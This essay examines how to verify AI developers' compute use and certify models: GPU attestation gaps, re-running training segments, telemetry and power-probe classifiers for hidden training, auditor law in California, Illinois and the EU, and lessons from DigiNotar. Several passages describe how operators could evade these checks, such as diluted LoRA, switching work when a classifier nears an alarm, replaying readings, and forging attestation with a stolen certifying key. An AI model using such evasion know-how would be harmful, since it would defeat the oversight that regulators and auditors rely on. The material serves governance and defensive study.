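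An auditor can narrow this gap by requiring every report to identify the GPUs it covers. In Protected PCIe mode, the attested virtual machine holds all eight GPUs in the server, leaving none for a hidden virtual machine. Blackwell servers can form protected groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs, according to Super Protocol (2026), a confidential computing company. If a report covers only four, the auditor has to ask about the other GPUs in the server.

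The auditor also has to request attestation repeatedly, because it typically happens only once, at start-up. A company could collect its report, shut down the approved virtual machine and assign the same GPUs to a different one. Requiring fresh reports at unpredictable times would make this difficult, since the company would have to restore the approved software before each deadline.

Super Protocol also reports that on 21 October 2026 Nvidia announced Confidential Bare Metal for its existing Grace Blackwell racks. With this option, the customer builds and secures the whole software stack, including the host operating system. This is more work for the customer, but it might suit certification because, if the measurement covers the software that controls the entire machine, there is no unmeasured hypervisor underneath that could start a second virtual machine.

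Small gaps matter because large data centres do so much computing. Gloria Z considers a site with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations a second. Together they perform 10^19. If 1% of this is unaccounted for, the hidden part performs 10^17 operations a second and reaches 10^24 after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. (The post rounds this to about 100.) A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets its strict threshold at 10^24 operations. The same calculation for other cases, with the EU's threshold for comparison, gives:

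| GPUs at the site | Share unaccounted for | Equivalent in GPUs | Days to reach 10^24 | Days to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 116 | 1,157 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 1,157 | 11,574 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 11.6 | 116 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 116 | 1,157 |

These times assume that every GPU works at full speed. At 40% of that speed, the hidden run that takes 116 days would take about 290. Either way, inspectors would have to account for nearly all the work. To keep hidden computing below 10^24 operations for a year at full speed, they would have to account for 99.7% of the work at the smaller site and 99.97% at the larger one. A certifier enforcing the EU threshold could leave ten times as much work unaccounted for.

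### Repeating a sample of the work

The most direct way to check a declaration is to rerun some of the declared jobs. Gloria Z describes a scheme in which all of a data centre's encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, and the company commits to a running list of declared jobs. The auditor picks some jobs at random. The company shows that each was on the list from the start, then reruns it inside a confidential virtual machine, where the auditor can check the result without seeing the model or the data.

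For training, the auditor would repeat segments of the run between checkpoints. Suppose a 90-day run on 10,000 GPUs consists of 10,000 segments of about 13 minutes each, and the developer has falsified 100 of them. As with sampled answers, an auditor who repeats 300 segments chosen at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one falsified segment. Repeating them would take 3% of the original run's computing, or 27 days on 1,000 GPUs, and might cost about $3 million if the run cost $100 million.

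If the developer falsified only ten segments, the same check would find at least one of them 26% of the time. Ten segments out of 10,000 could be enough to teach a model a hidden behaviour, such as obeying a secret password. Repeating sampled segments therefore works well for confirming the bulk of a run but poorly for ruling out a small addition. A training program that runs in a TEE and hashes every record it reads is better at ruling out small additions, provided the chip is sound.

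Repeating a segment of a job could also expose a company that overstates how much computing the job needed. If a developer claims that a segment occupied its GPUs for 24 hours, and the auditor repeats it on the same number of GPUs in 18, the developer has to explain the other six hours. Small discrepancies are harder to interpret, because slow disks, network delays and failed parts make even honestly reported jobs run at different speeds. If that variation amounts to a few per cent, the auditor can't distinguish it from undeclared work that used 1% of the computing.

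The method cannot find a job that the company never listed. For that, the auditor needs evidence about the chips themselves.

### Checking what is in a GPU's memory

Gloria Z suggests testing whether a GPU holds the model it is supposed to be running. The auditor requests a calculation that needs the declared weights at randomly chosen positions, and sets a very short deadline. A GPU that has something else in its memory must first fetch the weights and will miss the deadline.

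Suppose a model's weights take up 100 gigabytes, the GPU reads its own memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second, and the connection to outside storage carries 50 gigabytes a second. A calculation that uses every weight takes about 25 milliseconds if the weights are already in the GPU's memory and two seconds if they have to be fetched from storage. A neighbouring GPU with a fast connection could supply the weights faster than storage can, so the auditor would have to challenge all the GPUs at once.

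On a GPU with 141 gigabytes of memory, such as the H200, the declared weights would leave 41 gigabytes free for other work. The auditor could fill that space with random data and include it in the challenge, but an honest server needs some of the space for its users' conversations. With the same connection, a company could also swap the 100 gigabytes of weights in or out in two seconds, so hourly challenges would leave the GPU free for other work most of the time. More frequent challenges would catch this but would also interrupt honest work.

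Gloria Z outlines the idea without testing it. It seems best suited to a site that declares only inference with a few fixed models, where the correct memory contents are known and don't change. In training, the weights change at every step, and the auditor would need an up-to-date copy of them to check the answers.

### Recognising training from power and telemetry

Training uses a chip differently from inference. In inference, a model does a forward pass, which computes its output from the input. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight, and an update, which makes the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much computing as running inference on it.

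Ansari wrote in April that classifiers had recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but that nobody had systematically tested them against an operator trying to hide the training. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Rahman works at MIRI, whose proposed treaty would depend on detecting training.

A classifier judged from 30 seconds of readings whether a GPU was training a model, and it was right 98.2% of the time. It used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use, each recorded once a second. These readings do not reveal the model or its data, and collecting them does not measurably slow the GPU. They came from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, with one to eight GPUs per run. Of these runs, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352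 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing.

The classifier's false-positive rate of 3.06% would produce many false alarms at the scale of a data centre. If a site declared only inference but secretly used 100 of its 10,000 GPUs for training, the classifier would, at these rates, flag 99 of the 100 and about 303 of the 9,900 running inference, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be real. Waiting for repeated alarms from the same GPU would help if the mistakes were random, but it would help less if the classifier kept misjudging the same unusual job.

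Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they devised new ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier on them. The 20 families of disguise included slowing the chips down, imitating mining, mixing training with inference and spreading it thinly over several GPUs. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, they left out each family in turn and trained it on the others. It detected 92.2% of the disguised training in the omitted family on average, and at least 99.6% for every disguise that used several GPUs. This is encouraging because a large hidden run would need many GPUs.

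In the last round, the evader had a copy of the previous classifier. One program monitored the classifier's output in real time and switched to harmless work whenever it was closer to being flagged. Such tactics escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After retraining, the classifier detected every disguise it had been trained on, but it detected only 43–87% of the last round's disguises when they were left out of its training. The hardest to detect was "diluted LoRA", in which the GPU mostly runs real inference and occasionally trains a small adapter.

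Rahman and Tajdari argue that an evader cannot avoid the extra energy that training requires. This is true for a given number of tokens, but an inspector who sees only a power reading doesn't know how many tokens the GPU processed. Three million tokens of inference use about as much energy as a million tokens of training. The argument is stronger if the company must also declare its traffic and an independent network meter confirms it. Rahman and Tajdari also expect dilution to be uneconomic at frontier scale. But a company with paying customers could use their requests as the decoy, and would lose much less than one that had to invent decoy work.

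All of these results depend on the readings being genuine. A cloud provider that monitors its customers can assume this because it controls the software that collects the readings, but a company that owns its servers could send the inspector readings recorded during honest work. Rahman and Tajdari say that in this case their method would need tamper-resistant readings, signatures from a key in the hardware, and attestation of the monitoring program. The method would therefore still face the problem that the certified company holds the chips.

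### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) identified workloads without using the operator's software. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took five-second recordings at ten million samples a second. They recorded each of 17 open models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, ten times on inference and ten times on each of three kinds of training. With 25 other workloads, this made 930 recordings. A classifier sorted them into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

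The weight update was the most recognisable part of training. The GPU mostly waits for its memory during the update, so its power use dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp arranged the runs so that every training recording contained at least one complete update. A developer who updated the weights less often could keep the dip out of many five-second recordings, and an inspector would then need longer ones.

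They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They held out each disguise in turn, training the classifier on the other three and testing it on the one held out. It detected at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for diluted LoRA. An extra rule that checks for the dip raised this to at least 98%, but they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of how the method would handle a new one.

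| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Nine readings from inside the GPU, once a second | Current in the power cable, ten million times a second |
| Hardware | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs together | One H200 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2%, with disguised runs included | 97%, without disguised runs |
| Detection of diluted LoRA when new to the classifier | 43% | 48–88%; at least 98% with the extra rule |
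| How an operator could defeat the measurement itself | Forge or replay the readings | Tamper with the probe |

The disguises slowed training by 28–69% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. With a 69% slowdown, the hidden run that would have reached 10^24 operations in 116 days would need about a year to do the same amount of useful training.

Inspectors would have to attach the probes somewhere else in an eight-GPU server, because its GPUs sit on a shared board, whereas the H200 in the experiment was a plug-in card with its own power cable. They would also have to guard the probes, probably by staying on site. The recording equipment could be simpler, though, because the classifier worked almost as well using only one in every 256 samples.

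Taking fewer samples might also ease companies' concerns about secrecy. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical readings of this kind to recover models' architecture and weights, and even users' text, so a company would have good reason to worry about what else an inspector could learn from the probe.

Both methods can detect training but cannot tell one run from another. They would be most useful at a site where the company has promised not to train at all. At a site with a large declared run, a second, hidden run would produce the same kind of signal. The methods also would not reveal undeclared inference, such as staff's daily use of an unreported internal model, because it looks like declared inference.

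### Chips that are somewhere else

Measuring power for a whole site does not require a probe on each GPU, but it is much less precise. By Ansari's figures, training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That is 1.5% of the power drawn by a ten-megawatt site. To notice such a run on the site's electricity meter, an inspector would have to predict the power use of all the declared work to within about 1%.

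The hidden chips may also be in another building. Ansari rated twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI on much the same scale as in *Beyond Training*. The ones that bear most on completeness are these:

| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | Deployable | Chip-hours for each customer, but nothing about a company's own data centres |
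| Physical inspection | Deployable | A count of the chips at a site, on the day of the visit |
| Electricity monitoring | Deployable for rough estimates | Signs of a large undeclared site |
| A registry of advanced chips | Near-term | A list of who should have which chips |
| Location checks based on signal delay | Near-term | Evidence that a chip is roughly where its owner says |
| Counters of operations on each chip | Needs research and development | The chip's total work, whichever virtual machine requested it |

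Counters would help most with the second virtual machine, because they would show when a chip had done more work than its reports account for. The H100 already has performance counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner. Secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, according to an estimate the paper cites.

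The mechanisms closest to ready could give a certifier a rough count of advanced chips. Fewer than two dozen factories could make these chips in 2023, so a registry could start with those factories. A few dozen servers in known places can also send chips timed challenges. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up such a network and running it for several years would cost under $1 million.

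A registry would still not cover older or smuggled chips, which need not be in one place. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to ten billion weights on computers spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. A company could hide 100 GPUs by putting ten in each of ten rented rooms, where neither satellite images nor electricity records would show anything unusual. Finding them would probably require a supplier's invoice or a tip from an employee.

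## Who should be authorised to issue attestations

A chip can't verify that a supplier's invoice is genuine or an employee's tip is true, so someone has to weigh such evidence alongside the attestation reports and sign a conclusion. California passed two laws in September 2026 on who may audit AI systems, and Illinois and the White House have also set terms for auditors. None of these measures settles who should vouch for the chips or check their reports, although outsiders depend on those signatures as much as on the auditor's.

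### Four signatures on one certificate

Suppose a bank wants to confirm that the model answering its questions is the one that passed a safety test. A complete certificate would contain four claims, each with its own signer.

| Claim | Who usually signs it now | Who else could |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine | The chip maker | An auditor who has inspected the machine, in addition to the chip maker |
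| The report matches the approved software | A chip maker's or cloud operator's verification service, or the customer's own program | Anyone with the report and the reference values |
| The approved software deserves approval | The developer, sometimes after hiring a security firm | An accredited auditor or a government institute |
| The signer is fit to sign | Usually nobody | A state agency, an accreditation body or a group of governments |

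The choice of signer matters least for the second claim, because matching a report against approved hashes is a computation. If the verifier keeps the raw report, anyone with the reference values can repeat the check and expose a false result. Whether the software deserves approval is a matter of judgement, and two competent, honest auditors may disagree. The first claim is a matter of fact, but only the chip maker is well placed to know whether it is true, because the maker put the secret keys into the chip.

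Combining the claims can mislead people. Nvidia's service passes a GPU when its firmware matches Nvidia's reference values, but a customer who reads "verified by Nvidia" might think Nvidia had approved the model. A certificate should therefore name the signer of each claim.

### Six possible issuers

Any potential signer should be assessed on its independence, competence, access to evidence, liability for mistakes, and what happens to its certificates if it fails.

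| Issuer | Independence | Competence | Access | Liability | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Sells to the companies under examination | Knows the chip, not whether a model is safe | Its own designs and keys | Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models | Every report from its chips becomes doubtful |
| Cloud operator | May compete with AI developers or own shares in them | Already runs large verification services | The servers and the records of who handled them | Depends on its contracts | Customers can move, slowly |
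| Independent verifier | Good, if the examined company does not fund it | Can check reports, not judge software | Only what others send it | A small organisation could pay little | Others can recheck the saved reports |
| Private auditor | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Varies, and experts are scarce | Whatever a contract or law provides | Clients may sue, and a law can require insurance | Another auditor has to repeat the work |
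| Government institute | Free of the company's money, but not of politics | Can use secret knowledge of threats | Largely voluntary unless a law compels it | Often hard to sue | The government has to replace or reform it |
| International body | No single government controls it | Somebody would have to build it | Only what member states accept | Usually immune from lawsuits | The agreement it serves may collapse |

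### Chip makers and the certifying key

An Intel attestation report counts as genuine because a chain of signatures leads back to Intel. Someone who controlled Intel's certifying key would not need a chip to make one:

1. The forger creates a pair of keys on a laptop.
2. The forger uses Intel's certifying key to sign a statement that the pair belongs to a genuine Intel platform.
3. The new platform key certifies an attestation key, as it would on a real machine.
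4. The forger writes a report with the auditor's nonce and the hashes of the approved software, then signs it.

An auditor who followed the usual steps would accept this forged report. The forger could be a thief, a dishonest employee or a government that had ordered Intel to cooperate. The damage would be much wider than in the 2025 attacks, in which researchers took keys from individual machines. Intel can revoke one machine's key, but if the certifying key leaked, a verifier who checked only signatures could not tell invented machines from real ones.

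The chip maker's signature has no good substitute. To replace it, an outside body would have to be in the factory when the secrets go into the chips. Chip makers also have a strong commercial reason to guard their keys, since one proven forgery could ruin the market for confidential computing.

Chip makers are less independent than this suggests. Nvidia supplies most leading AI developers with chips, has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and signed the White House accord on AI alongside them. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are also American companies, and a treaty between the United States and China could hardly rely on keys that American courts and intelligence agencies might gain access to. It seems sensible to let chip makers attest only to their own chips, and to add a second signature where a government might pressure them.

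### Cloud operators and independent verifiers

Cloud providers know where their machines are, so they can also vouch for custody. They have the staff to check millions of reports, and a business customer may find it easier to accept a signed token from its provider than to check a chain of certificates itself. But a customer who receives only the token can't tell whether the provider checked anything.

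Cloud operators may also care about the result. Google develops its own models, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in AI developers. An operator might hesitate to fail a tenant that rents tens of thousands of its GPUs.

An independent verifier could do the same check without that conflict. The service would cost little to run because it only checks signatures and compares hashes, so a university or a consumer group could run one, and the bank could ask three of them. The verifier would still depend on others for its reference values, so if a developer puts the hash of a harmful program on the approved list, every independent verifier will pass that program.

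A verifier should return the raw evidence with its verdict. A customer could then send the evidence to a second verifier, so a dishonest verifier would run a real risk of being caught.

### Auditors, governments and an international body

Private auditors are the most practical choice for judging software. They can read code under a confidentiality agreement, repeat the build and interview staff. Many firms can work at once, and a regulator can withdraw one firm's authorisation without stopping the whole scheme.

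If AI companies choose who issues their attestations, they may pick the most lenient assessor. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, says in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims currently rest on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

Even honest auditors offer little protection if a company can hide failed audits. Suppose an auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system. A company that hires five such auditors, one after another, has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8^5), if their mistakes are independent. Requiring every audit to be publicly registered before it starts would expose the repeated attempts. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason.

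Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, don't need fees from the companies they assess. They can also run tests that require knowledge a private firm may not lawfully have, such as details of biological weapons. But ministers can cut an institute's budget or replace its head, and a government may not welcome a failed audit if it wants its national AI companies to beat foreign rivals or wants to use the model itself.

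An international body would suit a treaty, because neither side would accept the other's institute as the judge. The nearest model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its powers are limited, since a state can refuse individual inspectors and the agency sees only what its agreements allow. An AI agency would need its own laboratory and signing key so that it could endorse chips it had examined, rather than rely on the makers alone. It would probably take years to set up and would be too slow to certify a chatbot that changes weekly.

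For ordinary commercial certificates, it is probably best to divide the work. Chip makers would certify the chips, several verifiers would check the reports, accredited auditors would approve the software, and a public authority would decide who counts as an auditor. California's new laws partly provide for that last role. Government institutes could handle the few tests that need secret knowledge.

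### What the law requires of auditors

| Text | Who decides who may audit | Must a company have an audit? | When it starts | Hardware evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A state agency designates "independent verification organisations" | No | Criteria due by 1 January 2028, since moved to 1 May 2027 | Not mentioned |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency keeps a register of auditors | No | Ban on unregistered auditors from 1 January 2029 | Not mentioned |
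| Illinois SB 315 | The company chooses, within legal limits | Yes, every year, if it is a large frontier developer | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, if later | Not in the audit clause |
| White House accord | The company chooses | It has promised to, but no law compels it | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | Not in the audit clause |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities designate "notified bodies" | For some systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Not mentioned |
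| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission can appoint experts | Only if the Commission decides to evaluate the model | Enforcement from August 2026 | Only in a voluntary code |

California's governor signed both state laws on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency designates independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, has expert staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free of the examined company's control. That company may pay the IVO market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs for reasons such as false statements and poor cybersecurity.

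SB 813 does not mention attestation reports from chips, but it allows for them. Applicants have to list the technologies and methods they propose to use, so an applicant could offer to check a service's hashes between visits. The agency could favour such applicants without a change to the law.

A developer sued over harm from an AI system could offer an SB 813 audit as relevant evidence, but the audit would not decide the case. An early version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The weaker rule seems better, because a presumption would have given developers a strong reason to look for an easy certifier. California is now suing OpenAI over what the attorney general calls a loss of control, as ITPro reports, so the state could end up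 arguing against an audit by an organisation it designated.

AB 1405 is stricter about who may work as an auditor. It covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering. An auditor may not evaluate its own work, including a system it operated for the client, which would probably stop a cloud operator from auditing the servers it runs for an AI developer. It also may not assign anyone to the audit who had material responsibility for its subject while at the client in the previous 12 months.

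Each report must describe material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. This requirement could do much to reveal incomplete evidence, since an auditor who saw attestation reports from only a hundred of ten thousand servers would presumably have to say so. But the report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Licensed accountants can satisfy several of the requirements by following their profession's "attestation standards", which concern written opinions rather than attestation by chips.

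Nine days after signing, the governor issued an order to speed up implementation. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the new deadline for the register. The order also asked the agency for recommendations by 16 November on placing IVOs inside frontier AI companies and on an off-switch that the government could verify. Of these American measures, the off-switch comes closest to hardware evidence, because a regulator would need a way to confirm that the switch in the company's data centre was the one it had approved.

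Illinois is the only state that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, defines these developers as companies with revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. This would prevent Nvidia from auditing OpenAI or Amazon from auditing Anthropic, since both are investors in those companies.

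The Illinois bill gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably needed for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. That would probably cover attestation reports and serving code, but it is less clear whether the auditor could open a server. The lead auditor signs the report, and within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. No public authority approves the auditor beforehand.

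The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is looser still. Its signatories, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), who would assess whether the company's controls and monitoring work as intended. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Desai's critical article, *Schellman CEO* (2026), is subtitled "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is fair, though Desai's own firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a stricter rule.

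CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting with the administration on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and that they aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. That is a short time to choose an auditor for a frontier AI company, and it favours auditors that already have a contract.

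Congress may eventually set common rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, argues that outside testers cannot change how companies behave without other supporting tools. In a paper she co-wrote, she also warns that companies may capture the process and that the rules may keep competitors out. Both dangers would grow if the law required expensive hardware evidence that only the largest companies could supply.

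The EU has the most developed system for authorising assessors, but it applies to few of the models that worry regulators most. National authorities designate assessors, called notified bodies, which must be competent, independent of the companies they assess and, in most cases, insured. If a body loses its designation, some of its certificates can stay valid for nine months while another body takes over. An MRI scanner with a diagnostic model would normally need assessment by a notified body, because medical devices of that kind already do. Developers of most other high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assess their own systems.

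The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the models. A voluntary code of practice adds outside evaluation in some cases. Developers who follow the code are also expected to use attested trusted execution environments where appropriate, but to protect unreleased weights from theft rather than to provide evidence to a regulator.

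### What happened when DigiNotar failed

The web has relied on authorised signers for three decades, and its worst failures show what an attestation scheme should prepare for. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate that links its name to a public key and is signed by a company called a certificate authority. The browser accepts the certificate if the authority is on a built-in list. In 2011, almost any authority on the list could sign for any site.

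DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, had passed its audits. In summer 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue at least 531 false certificates, including one on 10 July that was valid for all of Google's sites. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and did not warn the public or the browser makers.

Someone then used that certificate to intercept Google traffic in Iran. Most browsers accepted it, but Chrome showed a warning because Google had given it a separate list of the authorities allowed to sign for Google's sites. In late August, an Iranian user asked on a Google forum what the warning meant. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, counted about 300,000 internet addresses that had encountered the certificate, more than 99% of them in Iran. It also found weak passwords and no antivirus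 software on DigiNotar's servers.

The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted signers, and the company was bankrupt within a month. But the Dutch government had used DigiNotar for its own websites, and it asked Microsoft to delay its update in the Netherlands so that those services would keep working. Microsoft did, so for a while Dutch users had to keep trusting a signer that was known to have failed.

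Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, published as a technical specification in 2013. It works like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends it to public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, typically within 24 hours.
3. The authority attaches the promises, and the browser rejects a certificate without them.
4. Website owners watch the logs for certificates in their names that they did not request.

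The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, so proving that one of a billion certificates is present takes about 30 hashes. Similar short proofs show that a newer version of the log contains everything in the older one. A dishonest log operator could still show different versions to different people, so outsiders have to compare the versions they receive.

In 2015, Google found certificates in the logs that were for its own name but that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued them in internal tests. After further problems came to light, Chrome had stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates by late 2018. Chrome has required logging for all new public certificates since April 2018. The logs could have revealed DigiNotar's false Google certificate within a day or two instead of seven weeks.

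### How far the comparison holds for chips

A chip maker is like a certificate authority in that everyone who checks a report relies on its signature, and a past audit does not prove that its keys are safe today. DigiNotar's failure to disclose its break-in also suggests that any issuer, whether a chip maker or an auditor, should have to report a suspected break-in within days and should lose its authority if it hides one.

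Removing a failed attestation signer would be much harder, however. Browsers had many other authorities to use, and a website could buy a new certificate in an afternoon. If verifiers stopped accepting Intel's signature, operators would have to replace the processors in a large share of the world's attested servers. The pressure to keep trusting a compromised key would be far greater than it was in the Netherlands.

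A public log could limit the damage from a leaked certifying key. Suppose Intel logged each platform's certificate when it shipped the processor, and the key leaked in June. Verifiers could keep accepting platforms logged before June and reject the rest, because the thief could not backdate entries. Outsiders could also compare the number of logged platforms with the number Intel sold. Intel might object that this would reveal its sales, but it could log hashes of the certificates and let an auditor count them.

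Logs help less against a dishonest AI developer. Google could recognise a false certificate because it knew which certificates it had requested. But when a log falsely shows that a server ran approved software, the only company that knows it is false may be the one that forged the report. If the forger used a key taken from a genuine chip, the chip's certificate would be in the log and valid.

Approvals are easier to police, because auditors can log every hash they approve and other experts can then ask why an auditor passed a particular release. If the auditor later loses its licence, the log also shows which certificates need review. AB 1405's requirement that auditors keep their evidence for ten years would help, but neither California law settles whether the old audits still count until the review is done.

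### Several signers and several kinds of hardware

Each of the four signatures in a full certificate supports a different claim, so one bad signature can make the certificate wrong. If each has an independent 5% chance of being bad, the certificate is sound only about 81% of the time (0.95^4). The four signatures therefore don't spread trust, which would require several parties to sign the same claim.

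A certificate might, for example, require signatures from three of five auditors, so that two corrupt auditors could not issue it alone and two absent ones could not block it. The same idea works for the chip if an auditor inspects the machine and endorses its key, and verifiers require both that endorsement and the chip maker's. Someone who stole Intel's certifying key would then also need the auditor's key. These arrangements give less protection than they seem to if the same company pays every signer.

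Running a job on several makers' hardware protects the result against a flaw in one maker's design, but makes the model weights easier to steal. If the verifier accepts a result only when all the machines agree, an adversary must compromise every machine to get a false result accepted. But each machine holds the weights, so an adversary can steal them by compromising any one machine.

| Makers' hardware used | Chance that a false result passes | Chance that the weights leak |
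|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

For n makers, each with chance p, the middle column is p^n and the last is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The real gain in integrity would be smaller because makers share weaknesses, as the 2025 attacks showed. Because chips round differently, the verifier would also have to compare test scores within a tolerance or use a whole-number version of the model.

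The trade-off disappears when a job involves no secrets. Compiling open-source serving code or checking attestation reports puts no weights at risk, so a certifier could do this work on several makers' machines and keep closed weights on one well-guarded type of machine. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so only users' prompts would need protecting, and a safety audit doesn't use those.

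Open chip designs help protect against hidden flaws and back doors in the part of the chip that measures and signs. OpenTitan, led by Google and the non-profit lowRISC, is a complete design for a small security chip. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a block that chip makers build into larger processors to measure firmware and hold the device's identity. Experts can compare products from different makers against the same published design, which is impossible when each maker keeps its design secret.

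Caliptra also lets the machine's owner require its own signature on the firmware in addition to the chip maker's, so that the maker cannot load a new version alone. In certification, the owner may be the company being examined, so an auditor would have to hold the second signing key.

The chip maker remains part of the chain of trust even when the chip's design is open, because it still certifies each device's identity. A forger with the certifying key would not need to find a flaw in the published design.
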